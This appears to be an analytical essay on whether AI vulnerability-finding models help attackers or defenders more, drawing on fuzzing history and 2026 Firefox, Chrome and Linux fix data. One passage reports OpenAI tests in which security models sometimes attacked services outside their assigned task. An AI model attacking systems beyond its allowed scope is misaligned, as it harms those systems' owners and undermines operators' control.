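- Early fuzzers helped attackers.
- Fuzzing later left defenders better off.
- Most other security tools have also helped defenders more than attackers.
- AI resembles fuzzing in the ways that produced this result.
- The transition ends, so that the long-run balance has time to matter.

The evidence for the first two premises is mixed. Early fuzzers helped outsiders, but there is little direct evidence that criminals or governments used them. Fuzzing became routine for defenders, but the number of zero-days that attackers are caught using has never fallen for long.

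### Three other security tools

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) are warier than Anthropic about security tools in general. Their paper, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, lists defensive abilities that attackers can reuse at each stage of an attack. For example, a tool that finds the cause of a crash helps a developer fix the bug, but it also helps an attacker exploit it.

SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for known weaknesses, fits Anthropic's pattern well. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it in April 1995. Critics feared a wave of break-ins, but no obvious wave followed, and scanning one's own network later became ordinary security work.

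Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, is a more mixed case. It packages working exploits, mostly for flaws that already have fixes. A tester can use one to show a company that an unpatched machine can be broken into, and a criminal can use the same exploit to break in. Which of them gains more depends on how quickly the company installs the fix.

Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Ransomware gangs used pirated copies so widely that in 2023 Microsoft and the product's owner, Fortra, went to court to disrupt that use. Companies learn from these tests, but it would be hard to argue that Cobalt Strike has helped defenders more than attackers.

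Three tools are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest why fuzzing worked out well for defenders. A fuzzer finds bugs that developers can fix for every user at once. Cobalt Strike gives its user control of other people's computers, but defenders have nothing comparable to fix. AI models can do both, so the history of security tools only weakly supports Anthropic's forecast.

### The case for defenders in the long run

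Bobby Holley of Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, is the most optimistic. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, he explains that browser makers never expected to eliminate exploits, but tried to make them so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste one. Fuzzers tested some parts of Firefox much better than others, and few people had the skill to find the remaining bugs by reading code. An attacker could therefore spend months of expert work on a single bug and be fairly confident that Mozilla would miss it.

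Holley argues that AI takes away this advantage by making every bug cheap to find. He had seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. He also doubts that later models will discover kinds of bug that humans can't understand, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. "The defects are finite," he writes, and he thinks defenders can finally find them all.

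Suppose a browser has 100 serious bugs and each costs $100,000 to find. An attacker who needs one pays $100,000, while the browser's maker pays $10 million to find them all. If the price falls to $1,000 per bug, the attacker pays $1,000 and the maker $100,000. The maker still pays a hundred times as much as the attacker, but can now easily afford it. This example assumes that the last bug costs no more to find than the first, which was not true of fuzzing.

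The number of bugs can be finite and still large. In the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), one participant imagines that Chrome's 20 million lines of code contain one serious bug per thousand lines. An AI that found ten a day would need about five and a half years to find all 20,000.

Chauvin also expects defenders to benefit in the long run, because AI will let them search much more code. Until now, attackers and defenders have each searched a small part of the world's software, so defenders rarely found the bugs that attackers knew. Fuzzing did not change this, in his view, because it takes so much labour to set up. Many important projects have low fuzzing coverage, and network protocols are mostly out of reach. AI is easy to apply to almost any code, so defenders could eventually find nearly every bug and leave attackers with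 no zero-days.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzing, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old bugs in that code. He reasons that nobody had searched most of the code for vulnerabilities before, and that severe ones are often easy to see for anyone who reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for timing bugs, weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and bugs in which a program uses memory after freeing it.

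Even if this guess is right, it is not enough to put defenders ahead. Under the earlier formula $Np(1-p)$, attackers have 9 usable bugs out of 100 when each side independently finds 10% of them, and 16 to 21 when each side finds 70–80%. The number falls below 9 again only when each side finds more than 90%. Chauvin's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his expectation that two sides with the same model would find many of the same bugs.

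On the podcast, Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, gives a simpler reason for optimism, which is that Google, Apple and Microsoft can run any bug-finding tool that attackers can, so they can restore the old balance or improve on it. He worries more about areas where attackers and defenders have different tasks, such as phishing, where writing convincing fake emails to executives is much easier than reliably stopping them. He also thinks the security industry exaggerates the importance of zero-days, because attackers usually break into companies in other ways.

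### New software and old devices

Schneier expects the result to depend on the software. Makers of new software can use AI to find and fix flaws during development, which favours defenders. Many older products, such as internet-connected cameras and industrial controllers, have no security team, and some can't receive updates. If defenders can find flaws in these products but not fix them, he expects attackers to concentrate on them. The best remaining defence may be an AI system that inspects incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the device.

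Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, makes a similar division in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay from March 2026. He worries about routers, printers and databases in regional banks and hospitals, which someone may have to patch on site, but not much about Chrome, iPhones or Android, which have expert staff and update themselves. A shortage of skilled attackers has protected the first group until now, because the few people who could write good exploits had more valuable targets, but AI agents are cheap enough to use on every target.

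Hospital systems take an average of 471 days to install a fix, according to a figure Guo and colleagues cite. If the makers of such a system published 20 fixes a month, it would be missing about 310 at any time, compared with 20 for a machine that updates within a month. If a device never updates, a public fix only makes it less safe, because the fix shows attackers the flaw without protecting the device. Rescorla's objection to looking for bugs is strongest for these devices. Anthropic's forecast could be right for browsers but wrong for these devices, possibly until their owners replace them.

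### Models write exploits, while fuzzers only find crashes

Ptacek accepts much of the history of fuzzing that Anthropic relies on. In a reply to a reader of his essay, he agreed that fuzzers produced a surge of new vulnerabilities, and that the field then settled at a new baseline where research looked much as it had before. But fuzzers also left large numbers of unsorted crashes, while he expected models to produce working exploits. XBOW's six-day attack on Chrome in August 2026 confirmed his prediction.

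Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that defenders can use exploits too, to prove to a maintainer that a bug deserves attention. All three have ties to security companies. They also doubt that cheap bugs will make the best attacks cheap. In 2024, one broker reportedly offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days, and buyers pay such prices for attacks that work reliably and avoid detection. But the paper came out in May, and the difficulty of building such attacks is less reassuring after XBOW's result three months later.

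Chauvin thinks exploit-writing mostly favours attackers, but he expects the problem to shrink as vulnerabilities run out, since an exploit needs an open vulnerability.

For now, models are quickly getting better at writing exploits. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's specialised security model GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model with the same set-up. Exploits matter most when fixes are slow to arrive, so this ability, which fuzzers lack, makes the transition more dangerous even if defenders do better afterwards. Chauvin also expects AI to help attackers move through live networks, a problem that could last long after software has few vulnerabilities left.

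### Attackers and defenders may find different bugs

Guo and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders might find different vulnerabilities in the same program because a model's output varies from run to run. Defenders could then outspend attackers on the search and still miss bugs that attackers could use. The researchers call this a hypothesis and give no measurements.

Repeated searching reduces the problem. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a particular bug in one run, a defender who runs it once will probably miss the bug, but the chance of finding it rises to 88% after 20 runs and over 99% after 50. Differences due to chance therefore matter mainly when defenders search very little or when a bug is extremely hard to find. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, one run in a thousand found the 27-year-old flaw. If that was the true chance per run, a second search of the same size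 would have had only a 63% chance of finding it.

The duplicate reports that curl receives suggest that different people often find the same bugs. But most of these reports come from people who want curl to fix its bugs, and an attacker can deliberately search in a different way. It is still unknown how much the bugs that attackers find overlap with those that defenders find, and this is one of the most important factors in the long-run balance between them.

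Guo and colleagues expect defenders to gain ground later in any case. They think AI companies could give defenders new models first, and that AI could write patches, check them automatically and help prove that programs lack certain flaws. When they wrote in 2025, defenders rarely used AI to fix vulnerabilities. By July 2026, models were drafting most of Chrome's fixes, so at least one large company now uses AI for part of this work.

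### Finding bugs may stay easier than fixing them

Attackers can tolerate far more mistakes than defenders. Zalewski notes that someone looking for vulnerabilities would be happy if half the results were real, but no company would accept automatic changes to its live systems that were right only 90% of the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the lack of standard ways to check AI tools slows their adoption in critical industries but doesn't constrain attackers. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) predicts that projects with little money will suffer most, since they can afford neither AI tools nor the staff to handle more bug reports.

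Pesoli and colleagues use a simple formula to show why cheaper searching may not make fixes much cheaper:

$$\text{cost per accepted fix} = \frac{C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T}{N_c\,\pi_s}.$$

Here $C_G$ is the cost of generating bug reports, $C_V$ the cost of checking them, $C_R$ the cost of preparing fixes and tests, and $C_T$ the cost of the maintainers' review and release work. $N_c$ is the number of reports, and $\pi_s$ is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities.

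Suppose a model produces 100 reports for $10,000 and half are genuine. Each report takes an hour to check, and each genuine bug takes another five hours to fix and five more to review and release the fix. At $100 an hour, the total is $70,000, or $1,400 per fix. If the model were free, each fix would still cost $1,200. An attacker doesn't pay for fixes and can stop after finding one useful bug.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because Anthropic checked reports before sending them. That figure covers only about the first month, so it mainly shows that bugs were being found faster than they were fixed.

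Schneier suggests that AI could also speed up repair, by writing patches and testing them on a simulated copy of a customer's system. Fuzzing faced the same shortage of people to fix bugs, and OSS-Fuzz never fully solved it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, doubts that defenders can rely on patching faster than attackers create exploits. It recommends stronger boundaries between systems to limit the damage from unpatched flaws. It thinks attackers have the advantage today but that defenders could catch up or even move ahead.

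### AI also writes new bugs

Schneier describes the software AI wrote in early 2026 as generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because many of the people who ask for it know little about security, but he gives no measurements. Holley worries that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand. The difficulty of finding bugs might then grow at least as fast as AI's ability to find them. Holley's argument that defects are finite and findable depends on people still being able to reason about the programs.

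AI can also catch these bugs before release, and Schneier expects it to learn to write safer code. If AI multiplies the number of new vulnerabilities by $m$, testing must catch a fraction $1 - 1/m$ of them before release to keep the number that reach users unchanged. That is half if the number doubles and two thirds if it triples. A company like Google or Mozilla might manage this. Someone who asks a chatbot for a small program and never tests it will catch none, although Schneier points out that attackers often can't obtain a program that one person uses privately.

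### Each stronger model may start the transition again

Schneier and Lie warn that every new model of this class could renew the danger. Guo and colleagues agree that rapid progress in AI favours attackers, because they can use a new discovery before defenders can distribute a fix. Fuzzing also renewed the danger on a smaller scale when a better harness or sanitizer exposed old bugs, but nobody released a far stronger fuzzer every few months.

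If Chauvin is right, these waves should shrink. Suppose a program has 1,000 old bugs and each new model makes 75% of the remaining ones findable. The first model exposes 750, the second about 188 and the third about 47. The waves cannot total more than 1,000 bugs, whereas in the earlier example each year's model revealed another 1,000.

Firefox allows a rough check of Chauvin's guess. Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in one April release, 180 of them high-severity, according to Pesoli and colleagues. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported another 81 previously unknown flaws, all high-severity according to InternetUA. If these 261 were the only high-severity flaws, Mythos Preview found 69% of them, which is close to Chauvin's guess. The true share could be much lower, because the total omits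 flaws that others found between April and November and any that are still undiscovered. It could also be higher if some of the 81 were in code that Mozilla added after April.

The waves would not shrink if new models discovered new kinds of bug. One of the podcast's hosts recalls that many systems that had seemed secure became easy to break into within a couple of months of attackers learning about SQL injection, a way of slipping database commands into a website's input. Zalewski replies that AI has so far found familiar kinds of bug in familiar places, and that developers can now eliminate a new kind faster than they could when SQL injection appeared. He concedes he can't rule out a large supply of bugs that nobody has thought to look for.

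## 2026: the surge of fixes and whether the supply of bugs is running out

If AI models are using up a limited stock of old bugs, the number of fixes should jump when a strong model arrives and then fall towards the rate at which programmers add new bugs. Projects in OSS-Fuzz followed this pattern, with a steep early decline that then levelled off. Firefox is a good place to check whether the same happens with AI, because several models have searched it in turn and Mozilla has published detailed figures.

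### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in Firefox in 2025, between 17 and 31 each month. In 2026 it fixed 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April alone, more than in all of 2025. These figures come from a chart in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), and Willison (2026) lists the chart's monthly values in a post of the same title.

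The rise began with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla then built a search system much like Anthropic's on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure, and added steps to remove duplicates and track each bug until the fix shipped. This made it easy to switch to Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150.

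| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The last two rows add up to about 78, more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Mozilla's AI system doesn't account for these. People may have been searching harder with the older methods, and some of the outsiders probably used AI models of their own.

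Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Mozilla usually bases this rating on the type of memory error that AddressSanitizer reports, without building an exploit. An attacker normally needs to combine several such bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection and take over a computer. Even so, 180 is a large number for Firefox. Anthropic describes the 14 high-severity bugs that Opus 4.6 found as almost a fifth of those Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a total of between 70 and 80 for that year.

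One of the bugs had been in the code for 20 years and another for 15. A third bug, like the FFmpeg flaw, depended on a count going above 65,535, and fuzzers had missed it for years.

In earlier years, outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by the same general method, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block the method instead of fixing each case. When Mozilla reviewed the agents' logs, it found many attempts to use this method, all unsuccessful. A design change of this kind also removes bugs that nobody has found yet.

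### Firefox after April

The monthly series ends in April. The next useful figure is for Firefox 159, released on 27 October with 167 security fixes, according to News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026). Firefox 150 had fixes for at least 316 bugs, so the number per release had roughly halved in six months. It was still almost eight times the number Mozilla fixed in an average month of 2025.

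*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) gives two reasons why comparisons between releases are rough. Since September, Mozilla has released new versions more often, so each one covers less time. Mozilla has also stopped grouping the memory errors it finds itself and now publishes a separate advisory for each. In Firefox 150, the 316 bugs took up only three catalogue entries, so the number of entries will rise enormously even if the number of bugs does not.

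TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) describes the October batch as one of the largest in recent months and attributes dozens of the fixes to OpenAI's tools. If that is right, the number of fixes fell after the spring and rose again when another company's model searched the code. Schneier and Lie warned that each new model would start another wave like this.

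### What a second model found

Before releasing GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, OpenAI reported to Mozilla 81 high-severity Firefox flaws that the model had helped to find, along with suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is about as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, and the model helped to find them after the largest clean-up in Firefox's history.

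Some of the 81 bugs may be in files that no agent had searched, or in code written after April, so Mythos Preview did not necessarily examine the code and miss all 81. In May, Mozilla was still directing its agents to particular files and functions, and said that it had not reached the end of Firefox's old bugs. But Mozilla kept searching with Mythos Preview and other models after the first 271, so the 81 remained after months of further work.

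There is a standard way to estimate a total from two incomplete searches, called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch $n_1$ fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch $n_2$ fish and find that $m$ of these have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the share of marked fish in it should equal the share in the lake, so $m/n_2 \approx n_1/N$ and the total is

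$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team finds 60 bugs in a program and another finds 50, with 30 bugs in common. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 bugs. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain.

The formula assumes that a bug found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some bugs are easier for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs that each team has a 90% chance of finding and 50 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. Each team finds about 50 bugs, and about 41 of these are found by both, so the formula gives a total of 61. Together the teams have found 59, so they would conclude that two bugs remain when there are 41. A large overlap may only mean that both teams are good at finding the same kinds of bugs. If the teams deliberately search different parts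 of the program, the estimate is too high instead.

Even without these problems, the result is very sensitive to the overlap. In Groß's comparison on V8, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and Big Sleep found 45. An overlap of 16 gives a total of about 104, of which both tools would have missed 38. An overlap of 31 gives a total of about 54, of which both would have missed 3.

The formula doesn't work for Firefox, because Mozilla fixed the 180 flaws that the first model found before GPT-6 Cyber searched. GPT-6 Cyber could not find them again, so $m$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. The closest figure to a measure of overlap comes from InternetUA, which reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known issues to be more serious than people had thought. That figure leaves out known issues whose rating stayed the same, and OpenAI may have given the model some of the 30 to assess rather than leaving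 it to find them.

When ecologists don't put fish back, they can instead estimate the population from the fall in the catch. If both searches find the same share $p$ of the flaws present at the time, the first finds $pN$ and the second finds $p(1-p)N$. With counts of 180 and 81, $p$ is 1 − 81/180, or 55%, and $N$ is about 327. About 66 high-severity flaws would then remain.

The two searches, however, used different models and different amounts of computing, so it is safer to treat the second model's share as unknown and work out what each possible value would imply.

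| Share of the remaining flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found | High-severity flaws still left | Share of the total that Mythos Preview had found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69% |
| 85% | 14 | 65% |
| 55% | 66 | 55% |
| 25% | 243 | 36% |

The table leaves out new code and the other high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed between the two searches. Including those flaws would lower the figures in the last column. Even so, Chauvin's guess of 70–80% for reviewed code looks somewhat high for Firefox as a whole, unless many of the 81 were new or in files that nobody had reviewed.

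Josh Aas is more optimistic in the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). He guesses that well-resourced projects could remove up to 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, and gives Firefox as an example. This matches the table row in which GPT-6 Cyber found 85% of what was left. Nobody can rule this out yet. The best test would be a third search by a different strong model, which should find only a handful of old flaws if Aas is right and dozens if he isn't.

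The three searches of Firefox found 14, then 180, then 81 high-severity flaws. The number rose in the second search because Mythos Preview was much stronger than Opus 4.6 and Mozilla put far more work into using it. A fall from one model to the next is encouraging, but a big enough improvement in the next model could reverse it.

### Chrome, Microsoft and Linux

Chrome had a similar surge two months after Firefox. Google fixed 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome 149, released on 2 June, more than 100 of them critical or high severity, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026). Chrome 150 also came out in June, so reports that give 429 as the month's total leave out its fixes. Google counts 1,072 fixes in the two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. If both figures were counted the same way, Chrome 150 had about 643 fixes.

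Chrome's higher numbers aren't proof that it had more bugs than Firefox, because the companies count and rate bugs differently, and Google was searching a larger share of its code with its own agents. Aas thinks Firefox probably had more unfixed vulnerabilities over the years, since Google could afford to look for them more thoroughly. Chrome's surge is better evidence of the limits of fuzzing. Google had run ClusterFuzz on the browser for over 14 years, and a different kind of search still found hundreds of bugs in a few months.

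Microsoft's monthly updates also grew. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* lists 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June vulnerabilities were Microsoft's own. For July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* reports a record 570 across Microsoft's products, so most of that month's growth was probably in Microsoft's own software.

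Researchers found more bugs in Linux without waiting for a new model. According to WeLiveSecurity, Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduate students at Arizona State University used earlier GPT models to find around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel. They then learned that Mythos had found 479, and attributed the difference to how Mythos organised its search. When they gave three GPT models a similar procedure, the total rose to about 600. It reached about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

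A team that stopped after its first search might have thought at 300 that it had found nearly all the bugs. This is a serious problem for any claim that bugs are running out, because a search that finds nothing new has only reached its own limit. Similarly, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old memory error in the OpenBSD kernel, which OpenAI disclosed in June, after Anthropic had already done a thousand runs on the system.

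However, Aas mentions rare projects in which AI models find few bugs, which he attributes to careful testing, a limited set of features and good choices of programming language. It is therefore possible for software to have few bugs left to find, though these projects probably had few to begin with.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same bugs?

If Holley is right that defenders can find every defect, the overlap between the bugs that attackers and defenders find will eventually stop mattering, because defenders will also have found every bug attackers know. Until then, that overlap determines how many zero-days attackers lose when defenders fix a batch of bugs.

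*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by Echo, a security vendor. Echo gave three models the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions and the same checks on the results. Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms and bugs that no attacker could reach, which left 121 possible issues. One of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's results.

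The three models made 143 finds in all, counting an issue once for each model that found it. Based on these numbers, if an attacker uses one model and a defender uses another, the defender would find about 16% of the attacker's bugs on average. A defender who runs both of the other models would find about 30%. To find the rest in these three projects, the defender would need to run the attacker's model as well.

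Echo's searches were too shallow to support its researcher's conclusion that a defender might never see the vulnerability an attacker is about to use. They cost $303 for Mythos, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, while Anthropic spent about $10,000 on FFmpeg alone. Two searches that each find a random 16% of a program's bugs will share about 16% of their finds, even if they use identical models, and the overlap rises to about 90% if each finds 90%. Brief searches of code with many bugs should therefore overlap little. Running the same model twice would help to test this explanation. If the two runs overlapped no more than runs of two different models do, chance alone could explain Echo's result.

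A capture-recapture estimate, based on how much the three models' findings overlapped, suggests that they missed more issues than they found. If each model found about 48 issues, any two shared just under eight on average, which gives an estimated total of about 300, with some 180 missed by all three. The estimate would be slightly lower if the models found unequal numbers, and the true total would be higher if some bugs are easy for every model to find. Many of the issues were minor. The models rated 55 of the 121 as high or critical, and testing confirmed 31 at high severity. The overlap on those 31 matters more to defenders than the overlap on all 121, and it could be quite different.

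Evidence from people with working exploits is more encouraging. In May 2026, two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. Contestants then withdrew five of the six entries against Firefox, according to SiliconANGLE. They may have had other reasons, but most likely several of them were relying on the flaw Mozilla had just fixed. Each was a skilled person who had chosen a bug worth building an exploit on, in one of the most thoroughly searched programs in the world. If fixing one AI-found flaw really did remove five of the six exploits, the overlap that matters most to defenders is much higher than Echo's 16%, at least in browsers.

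A smaller example suggests the same thing. OpenAI's Codex flagged code patterns that matched four of six vulnerabilities in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use, before those vulnerabilities received catalogue numbers. Six is a tiny sample, and matching a pattern isn't quite the same as finding the bug.

Both kinds of evidence can be correct. A heavily searched browser has few usable bugs left, so several people may find the same one. In a library that nobody has searched much, an attacker and a defender can each find dozens of bugs and rarely find the same ones.

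### The work of fixing

More than 100 people contributed code to Firefox's spring clean-up, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. The work continued after the spring. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) cites foreign media reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, compared with about 10% a year earlier.

That increase is fairly modest compared with the increase in fixes. If one release a month had 167 fixes, the team was fixing almost eight times as many bugs as in 2025 with 2.7 times the effort, so each fix took about a third as much work. The comparison is rough, but a fall in the work per fix is plausible, since the models now supply a test for each bug and often a draft of the fix. The drawback for Firefox's users is that the share of effort left for everything else has dropped from about 90% to 73%. If the old bugs are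 running out, the 27% should fall over the next year or two. That share may be a better sign of whether they are running out than the number of fixes, which depends on how Mozilla counts them.

Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, thinks AI is moving fast enough for engineers to fix weaknesses before attackers use them. But Mozilla has advantages that most projects lack: paid staff, users who update automatically, and free access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

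The Arizona State team fell behind even before its findings reached the people who maintain Linux. Its models found new flaws faster than it could research the details and propose fixes, and it counts a flaw as reported only when it has done both. OpenAI sent Linux developers 304 critical results with suggested fixes. According to an April figure from Anthropic, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

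Pesoli and colleagues expect the strain to be worst in open source, where automation can rapidly increase the number of reports without giving maintainers more time to handle them. Aas thinks it will become trivial to attack most projects that lack the money or the will to use AI. Some can't pay for the models, some have too few developers, and others can't get updates to their users quickly. This also affects large companies, because they use the same code. Chrome alone ships about 1,700 components that other people maintain.

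Every fix also has to reach users, and until it does, attackers can use it to work out an exploit. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed this with Firefox patches that had not yet shipped. Google is working on ways to update most of Chrome while it is running, and Chrome 150 on the Mac already restarts itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open.

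Installing patches quickly has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the incidents were linked or that a cyberattack was involved. The NSA outage was the only one that an official, the US director of national intelligence, blamed on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned the same month that badly handled fixes could cause more such failures.

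This could become common even if patches are as reliable as ever. If one patch in a thousand breaks something important, a company that installs 50 patches a month will have such a failure about once every 20 months. If it has to install 500 a month, it will have one about every two months. It can test each patch for longer, but that also leaves it exposed to attack for longer.

### When the flaw is in a standard

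On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No ordinary patch can repair these weaknesses. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government first, and see no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use.

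Heartbleed was a coding mistake in OpenSSL, and a short correction fixed it. In this case, a program can follow the standard and still be weak, so the standard itself has to be replaced. Both ends of a connection must use the same method, so a website can't switch off an old algorithm until its visitors' software supports the new one, and a browser that updates within days gains little if the server takes years. Equipment that never receives updates will keep the old algorithm until its owner throws it away.

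Fortunately, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are already available as a replacement and were designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. If two companies with early warning and plenty of engineers need up to seven months, hospitals and small manufacturers will probably need far longer.

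Keeping the methods secret gives everyone else time, much as OSS-Fuzz's private reports do for maintainers, but the secrecy has to last for years instead of 90 days. It will fail if someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses of this kind, which is a reason for concern, although they may have found different ones.

### Is there an OSS-Fuzz for AI?

OSS-Fuzz tests every new version of any important open-source project that joins, and Google pays for it. No AI programme yet does all of this, although several do part of it.

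Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promises up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, after which participants pay for it. In October, Anthropic moved participants into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify. Glasswing gives participants a model, but they have to run the search and fix the bugs themselves. Anthropic's free scanner, which radare2's maintainer used, is closer to OSS-Fuzz, but he also had to deal with the reports largely by himself.

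OpenAI says the tools in its Daybreak programme find and patch flaws in existing systems and stop new ones before release. It also started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers directly. Trail of Bits assigned all of its security researchers to the effort, which had covered 19 open-source projects by June, compared with 1,320 in OSS-Fuzz the previous summer. Experts who work through bugs with maintainers can offer more than an automatic report, but their help is hard to extend to a thousand projects.

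OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access in August, Blue and Red. GPT-6 Cyber is available only to selected Red customers, and OpenAI has not said when others will get it. The company rates the model's cyber abilities as Critical on its own risk scale, up from High for its predecessor, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The Hacker News reports that from 29 November, OpenAI planned to use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if the user had turned that setting off. This may affect volunteers on the Blue level.

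In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside its assigned task 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The failure rate fell from about one case in 18 to about one in 1,400. This makes unattended scanning more practical, since a company could hardly let a model search its live systems every day at the older rate.

Google runs the most continuous AI search for bugs, but mainly on its own code. Its agents scan Chrome every 24 hours and check changes as developers submit them. Google still runs OSS-Fuzz for other people's code.

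| | Who is covered | Who pays | Continuous? | Who writes the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Important open-source projects, 1,320 by August 2025 | Google | Yes | Maintainers, with some AI drafts |
| Project Glasswing and its successor | Selected organisations, then approved professionals | Anthropic at first, through credits, then participants | Up to each participant | Participants |
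| Daybreak | Approved customers, and 19 open-source projects by June | Mostly customers, though Mozilla had free access | Available to customers who set it up | Customers and maintainers, with AI drafts |
| Google's AI search of Chrome | Chrome | Google | Yes, daily and on new changes | AI drafts that developers review |

Searching for bugs could be affordable, but fixing them would cost much more. Anthropic spent $10,000 to $20,000 on each of its searches of FFmpeg and OpenBSD. At that rate, one thorough pass over all 1,320 projects in OSS-Fuzz would cost about $13–26 million, and Glasswing's credits could pay for that at least three times. If each project had 100 genuine vulnerabilities, and it took 12 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour to check each one, fix it and release the fix, repairs would cost about $158 million.

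Donations are far below that. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and Google and others gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a fund that helps maintainers respond to vulnerability reports. The total is $16.5 million, or less if the larger sum includes Anthropic's gift. Google also helped to found Akrites, which collects vulnerability reports in one place and has its own team to respond to them, so that maintainers don't have to sort through duplicates.

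## 2026: what attackers did with the same tools

Defenders produced the surge of fixes in 2026, but the danger of a transient depends on what attackers do with the same tools. In April, Google Cloud's *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) predicted a "critical window of risk", after which code would be harder to exploit than ever once developers used AI routinely. If that window has opened, attacks should have increased along with bug counts.

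### What Google counted

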